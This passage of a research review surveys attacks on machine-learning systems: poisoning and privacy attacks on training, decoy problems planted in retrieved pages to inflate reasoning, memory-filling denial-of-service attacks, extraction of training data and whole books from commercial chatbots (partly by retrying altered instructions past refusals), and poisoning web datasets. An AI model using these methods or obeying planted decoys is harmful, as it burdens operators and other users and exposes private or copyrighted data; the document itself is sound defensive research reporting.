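| ε | Loss on new text | Secret's score, in standard deviations from the decoys' average | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
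| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite. At that setting, training added some noise but gave no privacy guarantee for these results to contradict.

At ε = 10, a place in the top 100 means very little. The secret scored 0.67 standard deviations below the average decoy, and at least 31% of the decoys must have scored higher than that, whatever the distribution of the scores. If no more than 99 decoys scored higher than the secret, there were at most about 320 decoys, whereas a nine-digit number has a billion possible values.

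The guarantee would in any case have allowed a much better result for the attacker. It applied to single training records, and at ε = 10 it allowed an attacker's chance of a correct guess to grow by a factor of up to about 22,000, plus δ, which the paper doesn't report. That factor would raise the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number to only about 22 in a million, but with a shortlist of 320 candidates it would permit a correct guess every time.

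Al Mamun and colleagues have better evidence that differential privacy makes a model less useful. The model's loss on new text was 4.81 at ε = 10, compared with 0.68 for an unpoisoned model with almost no noise. A developer who reduces the noise until the model is useful again may end up with no meaningful privacy guarantee. But this result comes from one small model, and VaultGemma's developers got a usable model with an ε of 2 by designing the whole training run around privacy.

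Feng and Tramèr found that loose privacy settings leave little safety margin when the starting model has been tampered with. Developers sometimes accept an ε above 8 because they expect real attackers to learn much less than the theory allows. With the tampered model, an attacker who could only query the finished model learned nearly as much as the theory allows, though the guarantee held. Rashid and colleagues' attack was much weaker under private training. At ε = 10 it extracted 4 of 500 passages, compared with none from an untampered model.

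### The access these attacks need

The table compares the main attacks with copying the training files directly.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker must know | Access after training | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies | A few training records | The target record | Queries that return probabilities | Whether the record was in the data |
| Decoy numbers | About 100 examples per secret | The text around the secret and the model's architecture | Queries | The secret |
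| Model that has memorised the targets | The starting model | The target records | Queries that return probabilities | Whether each record was in the data |
| Data traps | The starting model | Roughly what the data look like | The weights | Some complete records |
| Model trained to repeat requests | The starting model | Common opening words | Many queries | Many of the users' requests |
| Copying the files | Nothing | Where the files are | Entry | Every record |

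The attacks that use only data require a training set that mixes outsiders' contributions with private records. They could apply to a chatbot trained on its users' conversations, but not to a model that a hospital trains only on its own files. The attacker must also know a good deal about the target. In the tests on vision-language models, the attacker had a patient's medical form with only the secret number missing. Someone with that much of the form may well have an easier way to get the number.

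The version of the attack that changes the training program requires an insider's access. Al Mamun and colleagues assume that the insider can't copy the private data out, but an employee who can edit the training program can usually read the data too. The assumption fits federated learning better, because each participant controls its own training and never sees anyone else's records. In a simulation with ten participants, one malicious participant made the shared language models assign a probability above 50% to 83–100% of the secrets it targeted. One participant in ten is a far larger share than one phone would have in training a popular keyboard. One existing defence also identified the malicious participant without rejecting any honest ones.

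Tampering with a starting model looks more practical, because anyone with an account can upload a model to a site such as Hugging Face. The attack then depends on a company with valuable data choosing that model. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file, so that users can detect an altered copy. A checksum doesn't protect users if the original developer is the attacker.

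Researchers also haven't shown that these attacks work on the largest models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments on tampered models used smaller ones. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters.

An attacker who uses mislabelled copies or decoy numbers also has to choose the victim before training begins, often without knowing whether the training data will include that person's record.

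## Laboratory experiments on overloading a running model

An attacker who wants to stop a model can overload the finished system instead of tampering with its training. A DDoS attack does this with a large volume of traffic, but a single request of ordinary size can also be designed to take an unusually large amount of computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), points out that such requests often pass filters that count requests or measure their length. The nearest older equivalent is an input that triggers the slowest case of an ordinary algorithm, such as text that makes a pattern search try a huge number of combinations.

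### Why some requests cost more than others

A language model does a round of computation for every token it writes, and its own output determines when it stops. Operators set a maximum length, but it is often high. Gu and colleagues report that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation. Changing a single character or token of the input could lengthen the translation and increase the computing time by 85% to 3,153%.

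Reasoning models add a second source of variation because they write out their working before they answer, and the length of that working depends on the problem. Many operators hide it, so a user who receives a short, correct answer can't tell whether it took 200 tokens or 20,000.

The amount of computation an object detector does can depend on what is in the picture. The detector first proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares them to remove duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair. One attack in the survey raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, which would raise the number of pairs from 5,050 to about 180 million.

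An agent that calls outside tools can also repeat whole rounds of work. In another experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker edited only the text that describes a tool to agents. The edits led agents to make chains of calls that used more than 60,000 tokens and raised the cost to as much as 658 times the normal cost, and the agents still completed their tasks.

Sponge examples, from 2021, are the best-known early inputs designed to make a model use more energy and time. On language models they often increased both about thirtyfold. They work partly by using strings that the model has to break into many tokens. One system split "athazagoraphobia" into four tokens but split a version with one wrong letter into seven. In a test on a live cloud translation service, a sponge example raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase was so large partly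 because the starting value was tiny, and the researchers sent one request at a time, so the test didn't show whether other customers had to wait. Results on images were much weaker. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that could not reproduce the original results and found that energy use on image classifiers rose by at most about 3%.

### Lengthening a model's hidden reasoning

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires no contact with the victim's system. The attacker puts a decoy problem on a web page or in another source that a chatbot may retrieve while answering a user's question. The text around the decoy gives the model a reason to solve it, but the answer shows almost no sign of the decoy.

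How hard a problem is for people does not reliably predict how well it works as a decoy. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but only 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on problems with many small steps that they can check and redo. Their decoys were mostly problems about choosing the best action in a series of states, which have this structure.

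The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o1 model used on five kinds of question, with and without the same type of decoy.

| Questions | Without decoy | With decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in short passages (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| Facts in long web pages (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| Where people think objects are | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times |
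| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |

The decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every case. The headline factor of 46 comes from the questions that normally needed the least reasoning, so it is a poor guide to how much an attack would add to a service that gets harder questions. On SQuAD, every answer was still correct. On the other sets, accuracy rose or fell by at most 8 percentage points, and none of the answers mentioned the decoy.

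Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Kumar and colleagues also hid decoy problems in files that coding agents read. The worst-affected agent, OpenCode, used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens. Claude Code used at most 2.8 times as many, but its output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500 because it wrote extra programs to solve them. All the code that users had asked for still passed its tests.

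An attacker with an account can instead directly send a question that takes a lot of computation to answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that cause very long reasoning. Such training normally requires running the victim model on each puzzle, which gets slower as the attack improves. Liu and colleagues avoided this with a small network that takes about 0.2 milliseconds to predict the reasoning length from the victim's internal state. Its predictions correlated fairly well with the real lengths (0.75 on the model used for training and 0.56 on others).

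In tests on seven open models and three commercial ones, the puzzles produced responses averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as long as those to ordinary queries. The paper also gives a ratio of 286.7, but that compares the length of the response with that of the attacker's short prompt, so it isn't an amplification factor. A detector that examined the prompts missed 99.8% of the puzzles.

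Liu and colleagues then simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile. Those requests took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed only about half as many honest requests as before. Each hostile request must therefore have used, on average, about 16 times as much computing time as an honest one. If the attack had multiplied computing time by only six or seven, hostile requests would have taken up 40% to 44% of the total.

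Other methods produce larger increases on easy questions. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) automatically removed premises from maths problems or swapped them between problems until the problems' logic broke down, which made responses up to 26.1 times longer. Problems developed on a small model also worked on large commercial models. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for text that makes a model start its answer by doubting itself and keep doubting itself. Responses were up to 31.5 times longer when the attacker had the model's weights, and up to 18.5 times longer when the attacker could only query the model. The attack also slowed responses from a service that the researchers ran on their own processor, and in extreme cases it exhausted the processor and stopped the service.

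### Why other users may hardly notice

Longer answers cost the operator more but don't by themselves deny service to other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested this with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor and made half to three-quarters of the requests hostile, using a strong earlier attack that keeps the model writing. Other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

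Continuous batching limits how much one endless answer delays other requests. A server handles several requests at once because this uses the processor more efficiently. With fixed batches, the next batch cannot start until the longest answer in the current one is complete, so one endless answer delays everybody. With continuous batching, the server produces one token for each running request, then immediately replaces any finished request with the next in the queue. On a server with 16 places, an endless answer occupies one place while the other 15 continue to take new requests.

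Wang and colleagues proved that, while the server has spare capacity and memory, a hostile request adds to the average wait at most the time needed to read its prompt, divided by the number of places. If reading takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the request adds at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer gets. This limit depends on the spare capacity and memory, since continuous batching doesn't add capacity to an overloaded server.

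### How filling the shared memory brings the delays back

All users share the memory that holds the working data for unfinished answers. Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack, called Fill and Squeeze, that aims to fill this memory.

Once the memory is nearly full, a request that needs more than is free can hold up everyone behind it, including people whose short questions would fit, because vLLM's default settings admit requests in order of arrival. If the running requests outgrow the memory, the server removes one of them and later has to redo its computation. A little extra demand at that point can make the server repeat a lot of work. The attacker adjusts the number and length of its requests to keep the memory close to full.

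The table gives the average wait for the first token, in seconds, over five runs. The second column covers three earlier attacks, sent at regular intervals regardless of the memory's state.

| Model | No attack | Earlier attacks | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | Fill and Squeeze, reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12–1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13–10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
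| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.08 | 0.10–13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

An average wait of 98 seconds would make a chatbot useless to most people. The table also shows an exception to the finding that longer answers don't harm other users. One earlier attack made users of the DeepSeek model wait 13 seconds on average, longer than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary text, and caused the server to remove running requests hundreds of times. The harm to other users therefore depends less on whether an attack is old or new than on whether the server has free memory. This may also explain why Miao and colleagues could stop their own service.

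The experiments used small models on a single processor with default settings, and the attacker had learned on matching hardware how to estimate from outside how full the memory was. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over more processors, the delays fell sharply, and with eight the attack no longer worked. But heavy legitimate traffic helps the attacker by using up memory. In a test based on real traffic records, attacking at busy times cost 40% less.

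### When extra work makes a whole system fail

Gu and colleagues argue that researchers too often report how much an attack slows a model without asking whether the surrounding system would fail. If one stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack makes that stage A times slower, the whole system becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. This has the same form as the formula for the load on a server. If the system normally takes time T and has a deadline D, it misses the deadline only when

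A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

When an attack slows one stage of processing, the total time can grow by a much smaller factor because it also includes the other stages. The attack that produced 19,000 boxes multiplied the number of boxes by about 188, but the total time rose only by a factor of 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

Besides the stage's share of the time, Gu and colleagues list five properties of the system that decide the outcome:

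1. The slack before the deadline, compared with the most work that an attack can add.
2. Any cap or timeout that cuts the work off first, which turns a delay into a missing or incomplete result.
3. Whether extra work builds up from one request or video frame to the next.
4. Whether other users share the overloaded resource.
5. What the system does when a result is late.

A chatbot might normally answer in 10 seconds, 8 of them spent on reasoning, inside an app that times out after 60 seconds. If reasoning time is proportional to the number of reasoning tokens, the reasoning can grow to 7.25 times its normal length before the app times out. A prompt that makes the reasoning seven times as long would produce an answer after 58 seconds. A decoy that makes it 13 times as long would need 106 seconds, so the user would get no answer. If the operator caps reasoning at five times the normal length,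 the answer arrives within 42 seconds but may be incomplete.

The effects described so far fall only on the person who made the request, but other users are also affected if the shared servers are already near capacity. Gu and colleagues describe a system in which a small model on each device passes difficult inputs to a shared cloud model. An attack that made the small models less confident raised demand on the cloud to 2.16 times normal without any additional requests. Because the cloud was close to capacity, the delay exceeded by only 1% of honest requests grew by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests were spaced.

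A vehicle has much shorter deadlines. Its camera system detects objects in each frame and tracks them from frame to frame. An attack called SlowTrack creates false objects that stay in the tracker's memory, so its workload grows. In a test on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, the number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. The survey's figures imply that the whole system normally took about 39 milliseconds per frame. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the system would be late if tracking became more than 4.3 times slower. The attack made tracking 43 times slower, and every frame missed the deadline.

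In a driving simulator, the same attack caused a crash in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. The delay may not explain all of the crashes, since the attack also destroyed the tracker's accuracy. If a vehicle were programmed to stop safely when its camera system falls behind, the same delay might leave it stranded instead of causing a crash.

Attacks on the detection stage look weaker. Researchers re-tested four of them on 15 models and found that they did not carry over between model versions or sizes. The models also limit how many boxes they produce, and the researchers concluded that no attack could produce enough boxes to take up even a tenth of a second on a graphics processor.

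### Defences and what they cost honest users

Operators can limit how much work each request may cause, but the limit protects a stage only if it applies before the expensive work begins. One popular detector has a setting for the maximum number of objects it reports. Lowering this from 300 to 10 cut the number reported under attack from as many as 300 to 6–8, but it didn't save the work of comparing the boxes, because the program applies the limit afterwards. A limit of 10 would also drop real objects from a crowded street.

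Limits inside the tracker worked better. Capping the number of objects and tracks it compares reduced processing time under SlowTrack from 139.90 milliseconds to 12.62, and also removing suspicious tracks reduced it to 6.27. With both measures, only 0.7% of frames missed the 50-millisecond deadline. On normal video, the cautious setting lowered the tracker's accuracy score by about one point, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57 to 15. Neither setting restored accurate tracking during an attack.

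A cap on a language model's output tokens directly limits how much computation and memory an answer can use, but it may cut off answers to difficult questions. Telling the model to be brief is gentler, but the model may not follow the instruction.

A limit on requests per account does little against someone with many accounts. Wang and colleagues say that a memory quota for each customer would stop any single customer from filling the server, provided the operator can tell which accounts belong together. Otherwise, the operator also needs a limit on all unverified users combined. In the shared-cloud system, adding such a limit during an attack from many false identities reduced the delay for the slowest honest requests from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the cloud then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unverified users, up from 2.8%. The refused requests went back to the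 weaker model on the device, and overall accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

A timeout stops a request from running indefinitely but discards the work already done. In a test on a chain of several models, an operator using batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds had to either let the system slow from 0.578 inputs a second to 0.006 or discard 96.7% of the data.

Fairer scheduling can stop a large request from blocking the small ones behind it. A server can let requests that fit in memory go first, or share its capacity equally between customers. Wang and colleagues expect this to remove most of the waiting that Fill and Squeeze causes at the front of the queue. But if the operator applies it too aggressively, requests with long documents may never get enough memory to start. Requests already running would still slow each other down.

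Screening inputs is less reliable. Kumar and colleagues found that three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts missed their decoys, which contain nothing forbidden. They also had a language model remove irrelevant material from retrieved pages. This step stopped the extra reasoning when they had woven the decoy into facts needed for the answer, but it cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. With a generic decoy, the extra reasoning remained and accuracy fell to zero.

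### The attacker's bill and the operator's

The balance of costs between attacker and victim depends mainly on who pays for the tokens. An attacker who plants a decoy on a web page pays to develop and publish it, but pays nothing each time a model reads it. Kumar and colleagues list a 2026 price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, the 3,900 reasoning tokens the model used under attack cost about 20 cents. If a popular page triggered this 10,000 times a day, the reasoning would cost $1,950 a day. The operator of a chatbot would pay for this if access were free or flat-rate, and a developer who is charged by the token would pay for it directly. The same number of tokens would cost more than five times as much with GPT-5.5 Pro, which is priced at $270 per million output tokens.

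Suppose an attacker pays a fixed subscription fee of $20 a month. A response of 18,759 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' tests, costs 94 cents at Fable 5's list price, so 22 of them would exceed the fee. It would take around 140 ordinary queries, whose responses are about a sixth or a seventh as long, to do the same. A company running its own model pays less than list price for the computation. Message limits also cap the loss per account, and the attacker needs another subscription to go beyond them.

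An attacker who pays by the token pays for the extra work, so the operator may earn money from the attack. The harm then comes from delays to other customers. Wang and colleagues estimated that Fill and Squeeze cost between $0.42 and $0.95 per run, assuming a price of only $1.50 per million output tokens. The run that made users of the Qwen model wait 11 seconds cost $0.75, which buys at most 500,000 output tokens at that price. The same number of tokens would cost $25 at Fable 5's price. Attacking a commercial service would probably cost far more, because the attacker would have to fill the memory of many processors at once.

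## Researchers' tests on commercial systems

A commercial service has protections that most laboratory models lack. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, filters may check inputs and outputs, and customers can't see the weights or the training data. Testing such a service shows whether an attack gets past these protections, what it costs at real prices and how the company reacts. But outsiders can't check what they have extracted against the training data. The company can also change the model at any time, and researchers have to stop before they harm other customers.

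### Making ChatGPT repeat its training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's paid developer interface. At first the model seemed to leak almost nothing. When they prompted it with random scraps of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without chatbot training.

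They then found that, when asked to repeat a single word endlessly, the model sometimes broke off after a few hundred repetitions and wrote unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was training data, and the rate of copied text rose about 150-fold. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the number at 27,171, or less than a cent per passage. The longest had over 4,000 characters.

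The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as names, birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, and found memorised ones in 16.9%. For the 2025 version, they used automatic tools to look only for phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5%.

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers used nine terabytes of web text from four public datasets as a substitute. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text exactly, so they could confirm only text that was already public. In a sample of 494 outputs, this method found copied text in 70, and a manual Google search found it in 150. The model may have invented the other 344 or copied them from sources that aren't online, and the researchers couldn't tell which by searching. An outsider could get real people's contact details out of ChatGPT, but the confirmed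 ones were already on the web, and someone looking for secrets would have no public copy to check them against.

The study also showed that a standard laboratory test can make a model seem safe when it still leaks training data. For this test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT everything except the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had written all of them before. The related model without chatbot training completed 75%. Chatbot training had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

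### OpenAI's fixes and the attacks that followed

Nasr and colleagues discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT then began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI also began blocking prompts that repeated a single token many times.

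This filter missed prompts that repeated certain two-token phrases. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes tests of such prompts at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. GPT-3.5 produced more than 100 tokens from a software manual, and GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis that closely matched one modern translation. Dropbox reported this on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking these prompts too.

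Blocking the prompts left the memorised text in the model, and Nasr and colleagues extracted it by fine-tuning in their 2025 study. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune their own copies of its models. The researchers trained copies on 1,000 short documents so that the models went back to continuing a text instead of answering as a chatbot. The share of outputs that contained memorised text rose from 0.3% to 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 1% to 20.5% for GPT-4. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, although the researchers had special permission to fine-tune GPT-4.

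Unlike the repeated-word attack, fine-tuning also gave the researchers some choice over what to extract. When they gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the opening of an excerpt from a published book, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in about 4% of cases. The attack's success rate on training data is at least this high, since some of the books may not have been in that data. The researchers thought the attack would be hard to prevent without significant changes to fine-tuning services.

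The repeated-word attack was much less effective on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it produced text from only 23 training documents at a cost of $113, or about $5 each. An attack that costs less than a cent per passage on one service may hardly be worth running on another.

### Recovering whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book.

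Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the researchers' instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They also adjusted each model's settings to avoid its filters and recover as much as possible.

Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is

words of the book in long matching passages / words in the whole book.

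To find these passages, they first look for exact matches that occur in the same order in the book and the output. They join matches separated by no more than a couple of words and discard any result shorter than 20 words. Then they join the remaining matches across gaps of up to 10 words and keep only passages with at least 100 matching words. This method excludes text that imitates a book without copying its wording. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* in different words, and its score for that book was zero.

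The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests to continue, but not the earlier attempts to get past a refusal.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
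| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

In this test, the researchers extracted the least text from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Even so, the 4% of the book they recovered is about 3,200 words. The model's refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after a refusal. The low figure therefore reflects GPT-4.1's refusals more than how much of the book it had memorised. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results because they used different settings for each and mostly report the best single run.

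*Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. The researchers tried 13 books, most of them chosen because earlier work had found that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised them heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, but most attempts across the four models recovered 10% or less. As a check, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data, and none of the models could continue it from its first lines.

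Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, so nobody could repeat that part of the test there. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so these results don't show how much their successors would reproduce.

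### Whether an attacker needs the full model

Nasr's and Ahmed's teams extracted training data from commercial large language models without having the weights. They used interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell to customers, and the most expensive run described here cost $200. These tests refute, for large language models, the assumption Calo and colleagues made in 2018 that extracting training data requires the full model.

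The tests provide much less evidence about the extraction of private records. A bestseller appears on the web many times, in full copies and in quotations, and repetition greatly increases memorisation. A hospital's record of one patient might appear only once in the training data, if a developer trained on it at all. A person extracting a novel also knows its title and opening lines, and can check the result against a purchased copy. Buying the novel would be easier than extracting it for most purposes, especially when extraction costs $120.

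### Buying a place in the training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could be sure of getting bad data into a dataset that developers use, without breaking into anything.

One attack takes advantage of expired web domains. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because the images would take up too much space or raise copyright problems. Users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a website's owner has stopped paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address.

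The researchers looked up the price of expired domains for ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

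To find out whether people still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered each request with an error message, so nobody received a bad image.

They tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M instead. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model put a chosen picture in the category the attacker wanted. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter wrongly treat a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such a filter would block that picture but still work for everyone else, so an attacker could deny service for a single input without any unusual trigger.

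Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot will be copied about five hours into the next. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

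They compared this with how long editors had taken to undo past edits, about 32% of which stayed up for more than an hour. They estimated that a well-timed attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than the English figure.

The researchers calculated the 6.5% without making any edits. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, and the researchers doubted that anyone could reach that share in practice. But an attacker may need a much smaller share. English Wikipedia has over six million articles, and 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in laboratory models.

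In response to the warning about expired domains, the maintainers of six of the datasets now supply a hash, a kind of checksum, for each image. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to reject any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely but also discards many good images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study came without hashes.

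The researchers also informed Wikipedia's operators, who acknowledged the problem. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

The cost is low enough to compete with almost any form of hacking, but the attacker can't choose who downloads the data or when. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

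### One bad example in a fine-tuning service

An attacker who contributes to a fine-tuning dataset can influence a model more directly. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), Gao, Pang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini write answers of the maximum length.

Gao and colleagues first tried to get very long answers without poisoning, sending seven models 125 requests for things like long articles or endless counting. The models refused or stopped early, and their average answer lengths stayed below 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write more than the longest answer in their fine-tuning data, so they supplied a longer one.

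OpenAI required at least ten examples for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on nine ordinary examples and one in which the model repeats something up to its output limit. The attack cost less than $1. When asked for any kind of repetition, both models then continued to the limit of 16,384 tokens, however many repetitions the request specified. Copies fine-tuned on ten clean examples had averaged 489 tokens for GPT-4o and 584 for GPT-4o mini, so the attack made these outputs roughly 28 to 34 times as long. The quality and length of answers to ordinary questions hardly changed.

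The attack affects only the customer's fine-tuned copy of the model, and everyone else still uses the original. To harm other people, the attacker has to offer them the copy or slip the bad example into data that another company is collecting. A company would normally fine-tune on far more than ten examples, and this test doesn't show whether one bad example in several thousand would be enough.

Gao and colleagues call this denial of service, but legitimate users would seldom trigger it because they seldom ask for endless repetition. An attacker who can query the fine-tuned model could send such requests on purpose, using the earlier poisoning to overload the system. The owner can limit the damage by setting a lower maximum output length.

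### Overloading a commercial service

In January 2024, while studying training-data extraction, Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox found that an eight-token request kept GPT-4 writing until the connection timed out after ten minutes. By then it had produced more than 10,700 tokens, and they estimated that the full answer could have taken half an hour. OpenAI later added a time limit of its own, although it didn't confirm the problem as a bug. The researchers sent individual requests and didn't measure whether they slowed the service for anyone else.

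*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic way to find such inputs. A program sends a model a 20-token prompt, counts the tokens in the answer, and uses the count to choose better prompts. It needs no information about the model's internals. The researchers tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from OpenAI, through a service that passes requests on to many providers.

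Finding a prompt that made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer reach the researchers' limit of 4,096 tokens cost about 10 cents, and doing the same for the OpenAI model cost 44 cents. An attacker would have to repeat the search for each target, since prompts that worked on one model mostly produced answers of under 800 tokens on unrelated models. The tests took place in June and July 2025, but Kumar and colleagues used their decoy problems on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and found that it was also vulnerable to this kind of attack.

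Immediately after mentioning commercial services, *ThinkTrap*'s abstract says that the attack can cut a service's throughput, the amount of text it produces per second, to 1% of normal. But Li and colleagues measured that loss on servers that they or their university ran. On the commercial services, they measured only the length of the answers. They didn't try to overload those services, which would have harmed other customers and might have been illegal.

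A rough calculation suggests that one account could do little to a large provider. Many services allow about ten requests a minute, which at 4,096 tokens each comes to about 41,000 tokens a minute. According to figures in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 88.8 billion tokens in one week in June 2025, or about 8.8 million a minute, so the attacker would add less than 0.5%. Hundreds of accounts might make a difference, but the attack would then start to resemble an ordinary DDoS attack.

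The researchers' own server was far smaller, and in one test it ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent ten hostile prompts a minute and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. After about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed.

Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server still slowed down badly with a limit of 256. At that limit, ten requests a minute produce at most 2,560 tokens a minute, or about 43 a second. Ordinary customers requesting answers of the same length at the same rate should have slowed it down too. The result is a fair warning to a small company that runs its own model on cheap hardware, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to Google or OpenAI.

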